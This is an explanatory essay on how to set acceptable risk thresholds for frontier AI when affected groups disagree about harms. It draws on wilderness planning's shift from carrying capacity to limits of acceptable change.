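# Setting acceptable risk thresholds for AI when affected groups disagree about harms

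## What is a risk threshold, and what do affected groups disagree about?

A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk a company or government will accept from an activity, set before deciding whether the activity may go ahead. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) began publishing their own in 2023 for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to name the points at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Setting these points requires a judgment about how much harm is too much, and affected groups disagree about that. An affected group is a set of people who share an exposure to a harm or a stake in the activity that causes it. For example, the patients of a hospital that criminals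 might attack with an AI system's help are one group, and the programmers who use the same system at work are another.

### Risks, tolerances, thresholds and red lines

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, causing a $200 million loss. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $2 million a year. A certain loss of $2 million a year has the same expected value, but few people would call the two situations alike. Many regulators also treat small and large losses differently, setting one limit for the death of an individual and another for accidents that kill a group, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

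Risk tolerance is the amount of risk, in likelihood and severity, that a decision-maker is willing to accept. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. By releasing the model, the company sets a risk tolerance even if it never writes that figure down. AI companies often set their tolerance implicitly like this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

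A risk threshold is a limit that a decision-maker states directly in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. In an AI example from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, with X and Y left unspecified. American aviation regulators have set a numerical limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

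A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards, and it serves as a proxy for risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A developer who finds that ability in a model adds protections or holds the model back, even if no one has estimated the chance of an epidemic. Some laws use a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues would keep these compute thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

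A red line is a behaviour, use or outcome that a government or company rules out whatever the benefits. One example is a ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, given in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the AI policy website of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation). The ban would apply no matter how much crime the cameras might prevent. Red lines can also limit how a system is designed. For example, a regulator could require a model to refuse every request for help with biological weapons, however the user words it.

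Writers on AI do not consistently distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI used "risk thresholds" to mean capability thresholds. This is misleading because readers who see the phrase will assume that someone has estimated the risk.

### Why developers mostly use capability thresholds

Capability thresholds have become the most common kind of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the industry, says this is because developers can test what a model is able to do but cannot yet predict with much confidence how much harm will follow.

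The difficulty is in estimating how likely a capability is to lead to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, treats a capability as a source of risk rather than a risk in itself. Suppose a model can write malicious code. Before a business loses any money, a criminal has to want to attack it, get access to the model, build a working attack and get past its defences. To estimate the probability of the loss, an analyst estimates the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiplies the four together. If each estimate is off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 81.

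There is also little data to correct them. Jackson and colleagues report that public records of software vulnerabilities typically do not show whether AI played a part. As criminals come to use AI routinely, analysts also lose the baseline of attacks without AI that they need for comparison. Expert judgment can fill some of the gap, but experts struggle to give informed answers when they have nothing to calibrate against. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to misuse them.

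Capability thresholds avoid most of this, but they have other weaknesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) objects that they mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside conditions that determine how likely it is. The resulting limit may be too strict if the people who would misuse the model cannot access it, or too loose if defences are weaker than the developer assumed. Capability thresholds also miss some harms entirely. For example, a test of what a model can do will not reveal whether an employer who uses it is violating applicants' rights.

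Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. This seems sensible, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because whoever sets a capability threshold also accepts the risk from systems that fall below it.

### Likelihood, harms and exposure

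People who argue over a threshold are often arguing about different things. Some disagree about how likely a harm is. Two biologists may agree that an AI-assisted epidemic would be a catastrophe but give probabilities for it that differ by a factor of a thousand. Jackson and colleagues observe that specialists in catastrophic AI risks contest both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers that go into them. People may also disagree about how many people an event would injure. These are factual disagreements, and they can be narrowed by evidence such as incident reports or trials that compare people working with and without a model's help. Evidence is still the right thing to ask for when events are very rare, although it may not come in time.

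Affected groups can also disagree about which harms count, and how much. A displaced worker and a security official, for example, could accept all the same forecasts and still want different limits. The risks of frontier AI include stolen money, deaths from weapons, the erosion of public trust, and discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these may seem incommensurable, meaning that there is no common unit for adding them up. They also find it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide which harms it covers. Under one rule that Koessler and colleagues sketch, only direct effects count, so the threshold would cover harm to users but not harm to workers whom AI displaces.

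Groups also disagree about exposure, meaning who may bear a risk for whose benefit. Sven Ove Hansson (2005) observes in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that an expected value leaves out how risks and benefits are distributed. Most people see a difference between taking a risk yourself to earn a fortune and making someone else take it for you, so two risks of equal size may not be equally acceptable. Some regulators account for this in their limits. In the United States, for example, oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter thresholds for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

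A hypothetical case shows how far better data could resolve a disagreement about risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe criminals who use AI to harvest email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages so that they can lock small businesses out of their files until they pay. Suppose a model would make such attacks easier but would also save software companies $20 million a year. One forecaster expects 4 extra successful attacks a year, and another expects 400. A flawless study then settles their disagreement by establishing that the figure is 40, at an average loss of $50,000 per attack, or $2 million a year in total.

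One of the 40 businesses is a dental clinic, though, and its patients say that the attackers copied their medical records, a harm not included in the $50,000. Counting attacks more carefully would not settle how much weight a patient's privacy deserves. The owners object instead that the gains, though ten times the losses, go to software companies, while the losses fall on 40 people who never used the model. Compensation or a say in the decision might satisfy them, but a second study would not. Evidence can still change people's views on both issues. For example, patients may mind less if they learn that the clinic had encrypted the records. But their response depends on the values they already hold, which may differ from patient to patient.

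### Why a number is still a value judgment

The flawless study describes a risk, but somebody still has to judge whether the acceptable limit is 10 attacks a year, or 50, or none. In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit brought together developers, regulators and people from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss risk thresholds. Their summary, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, records the participants' view that thresholds are full of value judgments, and that a preference for numbers can hide those judgments when the threshold is a probability.

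Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. British regulators of the transport of dangerous substances accept one in a million and reject one in ten thousand. The Swiss environment office, which sets limits for fixed installations and tunnels, accepts one in a hundred billion and rejects one in a billion. An accident with a yearly chance of one in ten million would therefore be acceptable under the British limits but a hundred times more likely than the level the Swiss office rejects. Part of the gap may arise because the activities differ in value or in how much it costs to make them safer. But these are reasons to tolerate more or less risk, not differences in the harm, which is 1,000 deaths in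 both cases.

Regulators set such figures in a few ways. They look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, weigh costs against benefits, or, apparently most often, copy another industry. Each method relies on someone's judgment of what things are worth. Maritime regulators, for example, took from aviation a ratio of social benefit to deaths, and estimated the benefit from company revenues. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, where a scientific advance may benefit the public greatly but earn its developer nothing.

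Defining a threshold's units also involves choices about which harms to count. In the American nuclear industry, the limit on individual risk covers people within 1 mile of a plant, and the limit on risk to society covers those within 50 miles. These distances determine whose deaths count towards each limit. For AI, the area may have to cover the whole world. A period of 12 months would suit the business year, but a terrorist group might need longer than that to build a weapon, in which case the limit would not cover the harm. Developers also have to choose a baseline if they count only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with, for example, rival models already available. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when every company measures itself against the others, total risk can rise without anyone detecting it.

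A red line is a stricter form of the same kind of judgment. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions against "universally unacceptable risks". The affected groups would first have to agree on which risks are unacceptable to all of them.

For now, developers mostly decide how much risk is acceptable. In its *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code for companies under the EU's AI law, the European Commission asks developers to describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers still choose the level themselves, although other people may tolerate a different level.

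### A precedent in park planning

Managers of parks and wilderness areas faced this gap between description and judgment long before AI developers did. A botanist can measure how much ground visitors have trampled bare around a campsite, and a ranger can count the parties a hiker meets in a day. These measurements don't determine how much bare ground or company is too much, and hikers, horse riders and commercial guides may each give a different answer. For a time, planners looked for a single carrying capacity, the amount of use a place can supposedly take before its condition or the visit suffers. From the 1980s, many of them instead wrote down measurable limits and checked conditions against them. Researchers can use decades of their plans, surveys and monitoring records to trace how a disputed value became a measured limit and whether that limit held. Frontier AI has only a few years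 of such history. The comparison is imperfect, since a trampled meadow can often grow back and hikers have little reason to deceive the person counting them. It is most useful for questions about which harms count and who bears them, and offers little help in estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

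## Why did planners give up looking for a single carrying capacity?

Park planners borrowed the idea of carrying capacity from livestock and wildlife management, where it means the number of animals of one species that a habitat can maintain. If a pasture can lose 120 tonnes of grass a year and still grow back, and each cow eats 4 tonnes a year, the pasture's capacity is 30 cows. This calculation works because everyone wants the same thing, a pasture that will feed the herd again next year, and because each cow has much the same effect on the grass. By the 1980s researchers had found that neither condition holds for visitors to a wilderness.

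### From the pasture to the park

In a 1936 National Park Service report on the Californian Sierras, Lowell Sumner asked "how large a crowd can be turned loose in a wilderness" without ruining it, and recommended keeping use within the carrying capacity. This was perhaps the first time anyone applied the concept to recreation, according to *Carrying Capacity*, a chapter of Robert Manning's textbook *Studies in Outdoor Recreation*. Managers of the period also spoke of a "saturation point". Stankey and Manning write in *Carrying Capacity of Recreational Settings* that managers found the analogy hard to resist because most of them had trained as biologists.

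Visits to wild land grew quickly after the Second World War, and in 1964 J. Alan Wagar, a researcher at the US Forest Service, published the first rigorous study of how many visitors such land could take, *The Carrying Capacity of Wild Lands for Recreation*. Wagar first assumed that ecology would supply the answer, and ran an experiment that simulated foot traffic on plots of vegetation, but soon realized that the study also had to cover what visitors wanted. Wagar concluded that recreational carrying capacity "is not an absolute value" that a botanist could find by studying the land alone. Managers could also change how many visitors an area could take by zoning it, building sturdier facilities or persuading people to behave differently. Ten years later Wagar doubted whether recreation planners should have borrowed the term at all.

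But in 1978 Congress required every national park to develop "visitor carrying capacities", and in 1979 new regulations required the national forests to limit wilderness use according to periodic estimates of the maximum use that would do no harm. Cole and Stankey (1998), who both worked in the Forest Service's wilderness research unit in Montana at the time, recall in *Historical Development of Limits of Acceptable Change* that they expected a deluge of requests for help and worried that managers would spend scarce money on capacities that nobody needed or could defend.

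An earlier plan shows how weak the basis for a limit could be. The National Park Service's *Backcountry Management Plan* (1973) for Sequoia and Kings Canyon allowed 50,000 overnight visitors into the wilderness between mid-June and mid-September. The figure came from average use in 1971 and 1972, so lower use in those years would have produced a lower limit. The planners believed that the land could sustain this many visitors, but they admitted that there was no definitive answer to carrying capacity.

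Many managers never set a numerical capacity. In a survey from the early 1980s that Stankey and Manning cite, managers of two-thirds of America's wilderness areas believed that use exceeded capacity at least some of the time. Only half of the managers reported any progress in setting a capacity.

### Visitors wanted different things

In 1964, Robert Lucas found the first sign that a single carrying capacity might not work when he tried to estimate one for the Boundary Waters Canoe Area in Minnesota. Canoeists with paddles minded crowding more than canoeists with motors, who minded it more than people in other motorboats. Lucas ended up with a range of capacities, depending on which group's view of crowding counted.

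The difference often comes from people's reasons for making the trip. Stankey and Manning describe a 1983 study of river runners in which those who had come to get away from others tended to report crowding, while those who had come to be part of a group found the same numbers satisfactory. Visitors with similar motives often agree about how many people are too many, but that agreement doesn't extend to other groups or to the public as a whole. A planner therefore has to choose what kind of trip the place is for before calculating its capacity.

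Researchers had hoped to avoid this choice by measuring satisfaction. If visitors became less happy once a certain number of people were on the river, managers could set the capacity at that number. In 1984 Alan Graefe and colleagues reviewed more than 50 studies and found no relationship between satisfaction and visitor density. This is weak evidence that crowds do no harm. People choose their own trips and make the best of them, and satisfaction surveys can miss those who most dislike crowds because they may have already stopped coming.

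Many of the studies in the review also concerned rivers. Lucas later found that satisfaction on wilderness trails did fall as people met more parties. How much these encounters mattered still depended on the person. Another study looked at wilderness visitors who all said meeting more than ten others was too many. Those who cared most about solitude and relief from stress rated their trip as poor 2.5 times as often as those who cared least.

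### Damage depended on more than the number of visitors

Planners might also look for a limit in damage to soil and plants, which doesn't depend on how visitors feel about each other. In *Spatial and Temporal Variation in Soil and Vegetation Impacts on Campsites*, Marion and Cole (1996) tested how this damage rises with use. They compared 29 campsites along the Delaware River, on the border of Pennsylvania and New Jersey, with similar, undisturbed ground near each site. Campers used the busy sites roughly five to ten times as often as the quiet ones, but the damage differed by much less.

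| Average condition in 1986 | Quiet sites | Busy sites |
|---|---|---|
| Nights of use per year | 3–10 | 40–70 |
| Plant cover, compared with undisturbed ground | 55 percentage points lower | 59 percentage points lower |
| Area with no plants | 74 m² | 246 m² |
| Total campsite area | 125 m² | 357 m² |

The small difference in plant cover was not statistically significant. A few nights of camping a year did most of the damage to a given patch of ground, and further use mainly enlarged the patch. *Wilderness campsite impacts* (Cole, 1982) also found that lightly used campsites on lakeshores in Oregon's Eagle Cap Wilderness had changed almost as much as heavily used ones. The median loss of ground cover was 71% on lightly used sites and 94% on heavily used ones.

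Damage rises steeply at low levels of use and then levels off, so halving the number of campers would cut the damage by less than half, and spreading them out can make it worse. On the Delaware averages, one site used 50 nights a year would have about 357 m² of disturbed ground, while ten sites used 5 nights each would have about 1,250 m² in total.

In 1988 and 1989, the Delaware managers cut the number of campsites from 116 to 87 and fixed a fire grate in place at each remaining site, so that campers would gather around it. Overall use stayed at about 33,000 camper-nights a year. When Marion and Cole returned to 19 of the sites in 1991, they found that the average area had shrunk by 30%, even though each site was probably busier than before. They attribute the shrinkage to the grates. Any single carrying capacity calculated in 1986 would have been out of date five years later, even though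 neither the river nor the number of people on it had changed.

The kind of ground matters at least as much. Marion and Cole also had people walk along narrow lanes of vegetation between 10 and 1,000 times a year for three years. On a forest floor of broad-leaved plants, 50 passes a year destroyed more vegetation than 1,000 did in open grassland.

Visitors also differ in what they do. Cole, in *Some Principles To Guide Wilderness Campsite Management*, points out that a party with a stove does not strip the area of firewood, and a party on foot brings no horses to graze the meadow. Large parties can enlarge a campsite and can damage untouched places faster than small parties do. It also matters when and where visitors meet, and wilderness visitors tolerate strangers more readily on the trail than at their campsite.

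Cole concludes that the idea of a carrying capacity makes no sense for a wilderness campsite, because regular camping of any kind will damage it. The number of visitors still matters in places that few people visit, where even a small reduction in use can prevent a lot of damage. Elsewhere, a limit on visitors restricts an input that is only loosely tied to the harm, as a compute threshold does for AI.

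### What use does, and what is acceptable

In the mid-1980s Bo Shelby and Thomas Heberlein split the problem into two parts. The descriptive part covers what managers can control, such as the number of boats or the location of campsites, and the effects. The evaluative part covers what kind of visit the place should offer and how much impact is too much. The capacity is then the highest level of use that keeps the impact acceptable.

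For example, suppose rangers find that a hiker meets one in five of the parties that enter a valley that day. This ratio is descriptive, and a better count could correct it. If a hiker should have to put up with at most 5 meetings a day, the valley's capacity is 25 parties. If 10 meetings are acceptable, the capacity is 50, and counting hikers can't settle which limit is right. Managers can also change the ratio. If they stagger starting times so that a hiker meets only one party in ten, the capacity is 50 even under the limit of 5 meetings.

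Planners who went straight to setting a capacity made both kinds of decision at once, often without noticing. A limit of 25 parties favours hikers who want solitude over those the rangers turn away, even if nobody argued for that preference. Stankey (1997) writes that the carrying capacity model presented a choice about values as a technical problem. Managers were attached to the model partly because it seemed to offer an objective, scientific answer. McCool and Cole (1998) add that managers could feel successful when they held use to a "magic number", even if nobody understood how that number related to conditions on the ground.

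In 1982 Randel Washburne, another wilderness researcher, asked whether numbers were necessary. He and other critics objected that a single figure leads managers to focus on turning people away, often the least popular remedy. Managers who wanted to keep campsites small and encounters between visitors rare could state those conditions directly, measure them, and restrict visitors only when other remedies failed. This became the basis of the method called limits of acceptable change.

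### The case for a number

Numerical caps have survived these objections, partly because they are simple to enforce. Zion National Park's 2001 plan set provisional limits of 80 day hikers and 70 overnight visitors for part of the Narrows, a river canyon. A ranger can apply that rule by counting permits. In Muir Woods, a redwood forest near San Francisco, the standard is that a visitor should see no more than 18 people on any 50-metre stretch of the main valley trails, 90% of the time. This standard describes crowding as visitors experience it, but checking it takes repeated observation, and a ranger at the gate can't tell whether admitting the next visitor will break it. Both examples come from *Parks with Carrying Capacities* (2016), an inventory by the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER).

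The law is another reason to have a number, but a weaker one than it appears, because an agency can evidently go without one for decades. Congress has kept the 1978 requirement that parks set capacities, but PEER complains in *National Parks Punt on Overcrowding* that very few have done so.

Caps also remain common in tourism. Researchers still calculate carrying capacities for destinations using various methods, and *Systematic Literature Review on Methods of Assessing Carrying Capacity* tracks how often each appears in print. In September 2023 the Greek culture ministry limited visits to the Acropolis in Athens to 20,000 a day, with hourly quotas. A headcount suits a site like this better than a wilderness because visitors enter through controlled gates and mostly follow the same route, and the main complaint is the number of people there at once.

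*Capacity Reconsidered* (Whittaker, Shelby and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest defence of numerical capacities. Its five authors had criticised one another's work for years, and several had testified on opposite sides of the same lawsuit. They agree that a capacity helps managers decide how large to build a car park or a sewer, and how to divide permits between commercial guides and people travelling on their own. It also helps local businesses know what to expect. Visitors may accept a restriction more readily if managers announce it before it is needed.

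The five could not agree on when a number is required. David Cole regards a capacity as an estimate of how much use a place can sustain, and would accept a rough estimate wherever use is far below it. Glenn Haas considers it an administrative decision, which courts will judge on whether it is reasonable, not whether it is correct. He would require a number whenever, for example, commercial permits or public safety are at stake. Doug Whittaker and Bo Shelby also want a number, and ask why an agency would identify a capacity and then ignore it. Robert Manning thinks measurable limits on conditions can sometimes replace a number. But all five reject the idea planners started with in the 1930s, that a capacity is an intrinsic property of a place, and agree that it may change when managers change their objectives.

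## How do limits of acceptable change work?

Limits of acceptable change (LAC) began with Sidney Frissell's 1963 master's thesis on the Boundary Waters. Frissell concluded that some deterioration is inevitable wherever people camp, so managers who allow camping have to accept some of it. He proposed that "a limit should be placed on the amount of change to be tolerated". Managers would choose the limit in advance and step in when a campsite reached it.

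Choosing the limit in advance matters because campsites wear out gradually. A ranger who compares a site only with its condition last year may never see a change big enough to act on. Staff also changed often, so few could remember what a place used to look like. Cole and Stankey recall that most wilderness plans gave staff little help because their objectives, such as "provide solitude", were too general to reveal a problem. The plans were specific only about what managers would do. Cole, Stankey and their colleagues wanted objectives that described the condition of the land and the visitors' experience precisely enough for outsiders to hold managers to them.

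*The Limits of Acceptable Change (LAC) System for Wilderness Planning* (Stankey, Cole and colleagues, 1985) turned this idea into a nine-step method. Frissell and Robert Lucas were among its five authors. The paper demonstrates the steps on the Imagination Peaks Wilderness, an invented place with features of several real ones.

### Nine steps in an imaginary wilderness

In step 1, managers and the public list the features and problems of Imagination Peaks that deserve attention. The wilderness covers 75,000 acres and is within an hour's drive of two towns. Most summer visitors go to the trout lakes at the western end, including Cliff Lake, which is two miles from the trailhead. Hunters come in the autumn, about half of them with horses. Two eastern valleys are home to an endangered ferret and a threatened plant. People complain of crowding at the western lakes, and managers want to keep some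 lakes without trails as they are. Such concerns can conflict, but nobody has to resolve the conflicts yet, because different parts of the wilderness may be able to serve different people.

Step 2 is to describe a set of zones in words, before mapping them. Imagination Peaks has three zones. In the "semiprimitive" zone, visitors can expect to meet others often and to see a few badly worn campsites. The "primitive" zone offers more solitude and less wear. In the "pristine" zone, campers almost never have neighbours, and most campsites recover within a year. No one was satisfied with these names. Some people thought "semiprimitive" sounded like watered-down wilderness, and others feared that "pristine" would attract crowds. The report called the zones "opportunity classes" because the Forest Service did not officially accept zoning in wilderness at the time.

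In step 3, managers choose indicators, the variables they will measure. Imagination Peaks has nine, including the number of other parties camped within sight or sound, the share of trails with severe erosion, and population trends for the threatened species. A good indicator is affordable to measure, responds to what visitors and managers do, and closely tracks the condition people care about. For example, the number of visitors per thousand acres is a poor indicator of solitude because it only loosely predicts how often visitors meet.

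Step 4 is an inventory of existing conditions. Rangers map every campsite, measure the bare ground, and grade the damage from class 1 (very light) to class 5 (severe). At Cliff Lake they also count occupied campsites on six occasions, in the evening or early morning. Some managers are surprised to find more campsites than they expected, but fewer in poor condition.

Managers use these data to set the standards in step 5. A standard is the worst value of an indicator that they will accept, and each zone has its own. For example, campers in the semiprimitive zone should have no more than two other parties within sight or sound in at least 90% of rangers' checks. The limit is one party in the primitive zone and none in the pristine zone. The standards for campsite damage follow the same pattern.

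| Indicator | Semiprimitive standard | Primitive standard | Pristine standard | Cliff Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campsites in any 500 acres | 15 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Bare ground in any 5 acres | 2,500 sq ft | 1,000 sq ft | 200 sq ft | up to 4,400 sq ft |
| Damaged sites in any 500 acres | 3 of class 4, none of class 5 | 1 of class 4, none of class 5 | 1 of class 3, none of class 4 or 5 | 5 of class 4, none of class 5 |

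Cliff Lake fails even the semiprimitive standards. Stankey and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are judgments and suggest using the inventory to keep them realistic. For instance, if hikers near the main entrances meet 10 to 15 parties a day, that helps define "fairly frequent" contact. But managers may simply adopt existing conditions as the standard, much as planners at Sequoia and Kings Canyon derived their cap from recent visitor numbers. Stankey and colleagues warn against doing this routinely, but they have no formula for how much better than the present a standard should be.

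In step 6 the managers draw two versions of the zone map. One favours recreation, and the other puts most of the eastern side in the pristine zone. In step 7 they work out what each map would require. One eastern area has two hunting camps run by commercial guides and about half a dozen other campsites. On the recreation map it is zoned primitive and meets every standard for that zone, some of them narrowly. On the other map it is zoned pristine, and the same conditions violate several standards, so managers would have to end the guides' permits there and close two campsites.

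In step 8, managers compare the benefits and drawbacks with the public's help and choose a modified version of the recreation map. They consider the drawbacks of reducing use under the other map excessive, and think other wildernesses in the region are better places to put preservation first. But after hearing from the public, they move one remote corner into the pristine zone. They had also planned to stop restocking the western lakes with golden trout, a popular non-native fish, partly because stopping would probably reduce visits. Anglers and others object strongly, so managers decide to start replacing the trout at a more remote lake and to keep explaining their reasons to the public.

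Step 9 is to act and then monitor. At the western lakes, managers plan to close about half of the more damaged campsites, allow fires only at designated sites, and encourage people to camp on sturdier ground above the water. They will repeat the full inventory every three years in busy areas and every five years in quiet ones, with informal checks in between. If these measures fail, managers can still set a carrying capacity, limiting the number of visitors by trial and error. For example, if hikers meet twice as many parties as the standard allows, managers might first halve the number of visitors and then adjust it after another count.

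The example is invented, so it can only show how the steps fit together. It doesn't show managers running out of money for monitoring, which later happened in real wildernesses.

### What a standard is

Cole and Stankey explain that a standard describes a compromise rather than the conditions managers would ideally want. Managers would prefer a wilderness with no worn campsites, for example, but they could achieve this only by keeping almost everyone out. In another of their examples, the standard is that a hiker should meet no more than one other party a day on 90% of the days in the main season, although nobody thinks one meeting is better than none.

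A standard is a binding limit, not a warning. McCool and Cole (1997), in *Proceedings—Limits of Acceptable Change and Related Planning Processes*, compare it to a "line in the sand". Once conditions reach it, managers have to do whatever is necessary to stay within it, even if this means turning people away. If they respond to a violation with further study instead, the compromise no longer binds anyone.

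The 90% figure allows for unusual days, such as holidays and popular weekends, without weakening the limit. In a season of 100 days, hikers may meet more than one party a day on up to 10 days, and managers don't have to respond. If it happens on an eleventh day, the standard is no longer met. Managers therefore don't have to impose a permit system for the whole summer because of one busy weekend.

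The wording of the tolerance also affects who benefits. Suppose the 10 busiest days bring 40% of the season's hikers. The standard then covers 90% of the days but only 60% of the hikers, and people who can only come on public holidays may never experience the solitude it is meant to protect. It also sets no limit on how many other parties a hiker could meet on those 10 days. Managers who want to limit crowding on the busiest days would need a second standard.

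A tolerance also makes monitoring harder. Suppose rangers count encounters on 10 of the 100 days, picked at random, and report a violation if more than one of those days is over the limit. A season that only just meets the standard would fail this test about a quarter of the time, and a season with 20 crowded days, twice the permitted number, would pass more than a third of the time.

The standards also limit managers, who should not impose heavy restrictions to improve conditions that are already well within a standard, because the compromise also protects visitors' freedom. McCool and Cole suggest that each plan include two lists of measures. Managers could at any time use preventive measures, such as teaching people to camp with less damage. They would save corrective measures, such as bans on campfires or limits on visitor numbers, for places where conditions violate a standard or soon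 will.

Some wilderness managers and users object that LAC allows places in good condition to get worse. If a valley has one campsite and the standard allows eight, managers may let seven more appear before they restrict anyone. Critics prefer a rule of nondegradation, under which no place may fall below its present condition. LAC can accommodate this rule if managers set every standard at least as strictly as current conditions. McCool and Cole point out that most wildernesses would then have to limit visitors. During the 1980s, damage increased in many wildernesses even where use hardly grew. A looser version of the rule would let some places deteriorate if others improved.

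Scientific evidence can inform a standard but can't determine what it should be. Ecologists have looked for a level of trampling beyond which damage suddenly accelerates, but none is apparent. A survey of how many other people hikers will tolerate meeting covers only one side of the compromise, unless the hikers know how many people would have to stay at home under that limit. McCool and Cole conclude that no standard is more "scientifically valid" than any other.

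McCool and Cole also consider when managers may change a standard. If the measures needed to meet it do more harm than the original problem, the standard was poor and managers should revise it. Ideally they discover this in step 7, before they adopt the plan. But if they relax a standard whenever conditions violate it, they eliminate problems only on paper. Slow changes in public taste are harder to handle. A wilderness may need to suit each generation to keep public support, but if each generation accepts a little more crowding than the last, solitude will eventually vanish. McCool and Cole suggest letting standards evolve in some zones and fixing them in others, and say the issue needs more debate.

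### The national parks' version

In 1992 the National Park Service began adapting the method for parks, including their busier areas with roads and visitor centres. *The Visitor Experience and Resource Protection (VERP) Framework* (National Park Service, 1997) keeps the zones, indicators and minimum standards, and requires managers to act when conditions violate a standard or deteriorate towards one. The main difference is that VERP planners start by writing down the park's purpose and what makes it significant, whereas LAC planners start with a list of issues. Hof and Lime (1997), in *Visitor Experience and Resource Protection Framework in the National Park System*, reason that an issue is an obstacle between present and desired conditions, so planners can't identify one until they know what conditions they want. Nilsen and Tayler (1997) identify another weakness of LAC, that a plan driven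 by issues may give no direction on subjects nobody is currently worried about. McCool and Cole accepted the point and recommended adding a first step on goals to LAC. The Park Service chose to leave VERP's measurable standards to a later plan, and Hof and Lime worry that the public would therefore have to support the zones before seeing the trade-offs. American land agencies have since adopted a common successor, which *Visitor use management framework* describes as consistent with both methods.

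### Which goal gives way last

As other planners took up the method, its inventors had to define it without reference to camping and hiking. Cole and Stankey reduce it to six steps. McCool and Cole apply the same logic to Missoula, Montana, where many people heat their homes with wood and winter weather traps the smoke in the valley. The local government had arrived at much the same approach without calling it LAC.

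| Step | Wilderness | Missoula |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two goals conflict | Natural conditions and solitude; free access for visitors | Healthy air; freedom to burn wood |
| 2. Both have to give way somewhat | Some wear and company; some restrictions | Some smoke; some days without stoves |
| 3. One goal is made ultimately constraining | Natural conditions and solitude | Healthy air |
| 4. Only this goal gets standards | Limits on campsite damage and encounters | Limit on particles in the air |
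| 5. It gives way first, down to the standard | Visitors come freely while conditions worsen | Residents burn wood while the air worsens |
| 6. The other goal then gives way without limit | Managers restrict visitors as much as necessary | The city prohibits the use of stoves |

The ultimately constraining goal is the one that prevails once its standard is reached. Choosing it is the main value judgment in the method because it determines which group loses out when demand grows. Suppose 100 parties want to camp at a lake each night, and the standard for encounters allows 60. Managers turn away 40. If demand doubles, they turn away 140, and the plan has no rule to protect those people.

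Managers could instead have set the standard for access, promising to refuse no more than 10% of applicants. They would then admit 90 parties, or 180 if demand doubled, whatever happened to the lake. Both plans are compromises, and both can use the same ecological data and survey of campers.

Cole and Stankey admit that they and their colleagues never debated this choice. They had assumed that wilderness conditions should set the final limit, as agency policy and most writing about wilderness did. They also knew of a similar approach in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, which limited how far air quality could fall from a clean baseline. They did not discuss other ways to compromise, such as letting each goal give way a little in turn, even though the method was meant to bring value judgments into the open.

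Their assumption was easier to defend in wilderness than elsewhere. Stankey and colleagues read the Wilderness Act of 1964 as permitting recreation only if it leaves the essential character of the land intact. Visitors also have more protection in practice than the six steps suggest. At Imagination Peaks, managers rejected the stricter map because it would have restricted visitors too much. Access can therefore influence where managers draw zones and set standards, even though no standard covers access itself. Once the plan is in force, access loses that influence unless managers reopen the plan.

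The ranking of goals can also change with the problem. *Defining Fire and Wilderness Objectives* (Cole, 1995) applies LAC to natural fires, which managers would let burn until they exceeded preset criteria for threats, such as threats to life and property. Safety is the ultimately constraining goal here, and natural conditions give way to it. This required a new kind of indicator, because the 1985 report had allowed only resource and social conditions, such as bare ground or encounters, and managers need to act before a fire destroys a house. McCool and Cole therefore recommended widening the definition of an indicator to include risk, such as the risk that a fire will burn outside the wilderness.

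### When the method is no use

Cole and Stankey consider LAC of little value when no goals conflict. Better signs and well-kept toilets cost money but rarely interfere with a park's other goals. Managers should make these facilities as good as they can, and a minimum acceptable standard might encourage them to stop too early.

Limits of acceptable change is also the wrong method when one goal allows no compromise. If managers will tolerate no disturbance of a prehistoric site, they have no acceptable amount of damage to negotiate. They should protect the site from the start and restrict access as much as that requires. Likewise, if an AI harm is a red line, there is no acceptable amount of it to negotiate.

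LAC also needs a standard that people can measure and meet. Its inventors never settled whether a standard in words could be enough. They thought it much worse than a number, because two rangers might disagree about whether conditions violate it, but they recognised that some important qualities may be impossible to quantify. Solitude is one of the difficult cases, because managers can limit encounters but can't ensure that a visitor feels alone. McCool and Cole don't think managers should be held responsible for a trip spoiled by mosquitoes or a quarrel with a spouse.

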